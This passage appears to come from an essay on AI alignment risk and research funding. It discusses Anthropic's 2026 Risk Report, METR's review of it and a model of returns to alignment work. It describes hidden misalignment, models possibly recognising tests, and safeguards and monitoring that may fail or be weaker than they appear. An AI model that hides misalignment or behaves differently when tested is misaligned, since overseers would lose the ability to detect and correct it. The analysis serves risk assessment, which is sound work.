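A layer may also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second such report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its automatic filters for dangerous requests. The gap affected protection against known chemical and biological weapons, not misalignment, but safeguards against misalignment could fail in the same way. If two layers each independently stop 90% of attempts, 1% get through. If one of them is off, 10% get through, while the people in charge still believe the figure is 1%. Regular tests of each layer are therefore valuable even when the layers are good.

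### What keeps present risk low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a layered argument about real systems. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely. It also relies on backup safeguards, which it considers likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment but only somewhat likely to prevent one from hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does.

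The claim that hidden misalignment is very unlikely rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to produce misaligned ones, the details of how the company trained the new models, and direct tests. Anthropic describes each line as showing only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If each line alone cut the odds threefold, four independent lines would cut them 81-fold, but four lines with the same blind spot would cut them only threefold. Anthropic lists one possible blind spot among its limitations: its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would weaken the tests for both misalignment and hidden abilities.

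METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the present risk low, but they thought the main reason was the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

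The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, though METR says the company redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change before publication. Because the reviewers depended on the company's own account, their agreement is modest evidence that the risk is low. Their view that the safeguards contribute little to keeping the risk low is more telling, because it goes against the company's interest.

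If the reviewers are right, most of the protection comes from the limits of models' capabilities, which AI companies are working to remove. A month later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of task that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Most of the tasks involve software, so the trend doesn't show how quickly models are getting better at evading safeguards, but it gives little reason to expect their limits to last.

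An example with invented figures shows why this matters for planning. If there is a 2% chance that a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a 30% chance that its training has failed and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail, the risk is 0.3%. If a later model is certainly capable enough and nothing else has changed, the risk is 15%. Halving the chance that safeguards fail removes 0.15 percentage points of risk today and 7.5 points later. Better safeguards take years to develop, so a low risk today isn't a reason to put off the work.

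### When solving some of the parts is worth something

The analysis so far has considered only whether a catastrophe happens. Many alignment problems also cause smaller harms, and fixing one of these problems is useful even if the rest remain. For example, a model that flatters its users less gives better advice, whether or not anyone works out how to oversee systems smarter than people.

Let *w* be the share of the total benefit that comes from solving parts separately, and let the rest come only when researchers have solved all *n* parts. With effort split evenly, so that each part receives *u* and has a chance *F*(*u*) of success, the expected benefit is

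*V*(*X*) = *w* × *F*(*u*) + (1 − *w*) × *F*(*u*)ⁿ

An extra unit of effort therefore adds

*V*′(*X*) = *f*(*u*) × (*w*/*n* + (1 − *w*) × *F*(*u*)ⁿ⁻¹)

where *f* is the slope of *F*. When effort is low, *F*ⁿ⁻¹ is close to zero, and nearly all of the gain comes from the *w*/*n*. That term is constant, so the gain falls as *f* does, exactly as it would for an additive problem. As effort grows, the second term takes over. The table gives the gain from one more researcher-year on five parts, each with a difficulty between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, in thousandths of a percentage point of the total benefit.

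| Effort already spent (researcher-years) | All benefit depends on solving every part | 10% of the benefit comes from separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

If a tenth of the benefit is set aside for separate parts, an early researcher-year becomes more than 600 times as valuable, while the value of a late one hardly changes. This also removes the increasing returns. In this example, returns never increase if the separate share is above 18% for two parts, 3.4% for three, 1.8% for five or 26% for ten.

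The high figure for ten parts again comes partly from the box's sharp upper edge. If we replace the box with the bell curve and ignore the first ten researcher-years, the limits are about 6% for three parts, 7.5% for five and 14% for ten. Under either assumption, someone who thinks at least a quarter of the benefit comes from separate parts should expect diminishing returns almost throughout.

The size of the share depends partly on values. A government that worries mainly about fraud and bad medical advice might put it above half, while a donor who cares only about human extinction might put it near zero. The share could be negative for some parts. If companies release a dangerous system as soon as they have fixed its visible faults, as Wei Dai fears, fixing those faults alone does harm.

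Diminishing returns can also be small. If only 2% of the benefit comes from separate parts, the first 1,000 researcher-years on the five-part problem produce about 1% of the total benefit. A donor choosing between alignment and another cause should look mainly at that figure. Whether returns diminish matters more to a small donor deciding whether to wait and pool money with others, and here diminishing returns give that donor little reason to wait.

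The separate share also affects how to divide a small budget. Suppose again that part B is ten times harder than part A. If all the benefit depends on both parts, the best plan for 200 researcher-years puts most of the effort into B. If 20% of the benefit instead comes from the parts separately, half from each, it is better to spend all 200 on A. This yields 3.3% of the total benefit, compared with 2.9% from the best plan that also funds B. With 10,000 researcher-years and the same 20% share, it is better to divide the effort between the two, which yields about 34% of the benefit, compared with 7.5% from spending everything on A.
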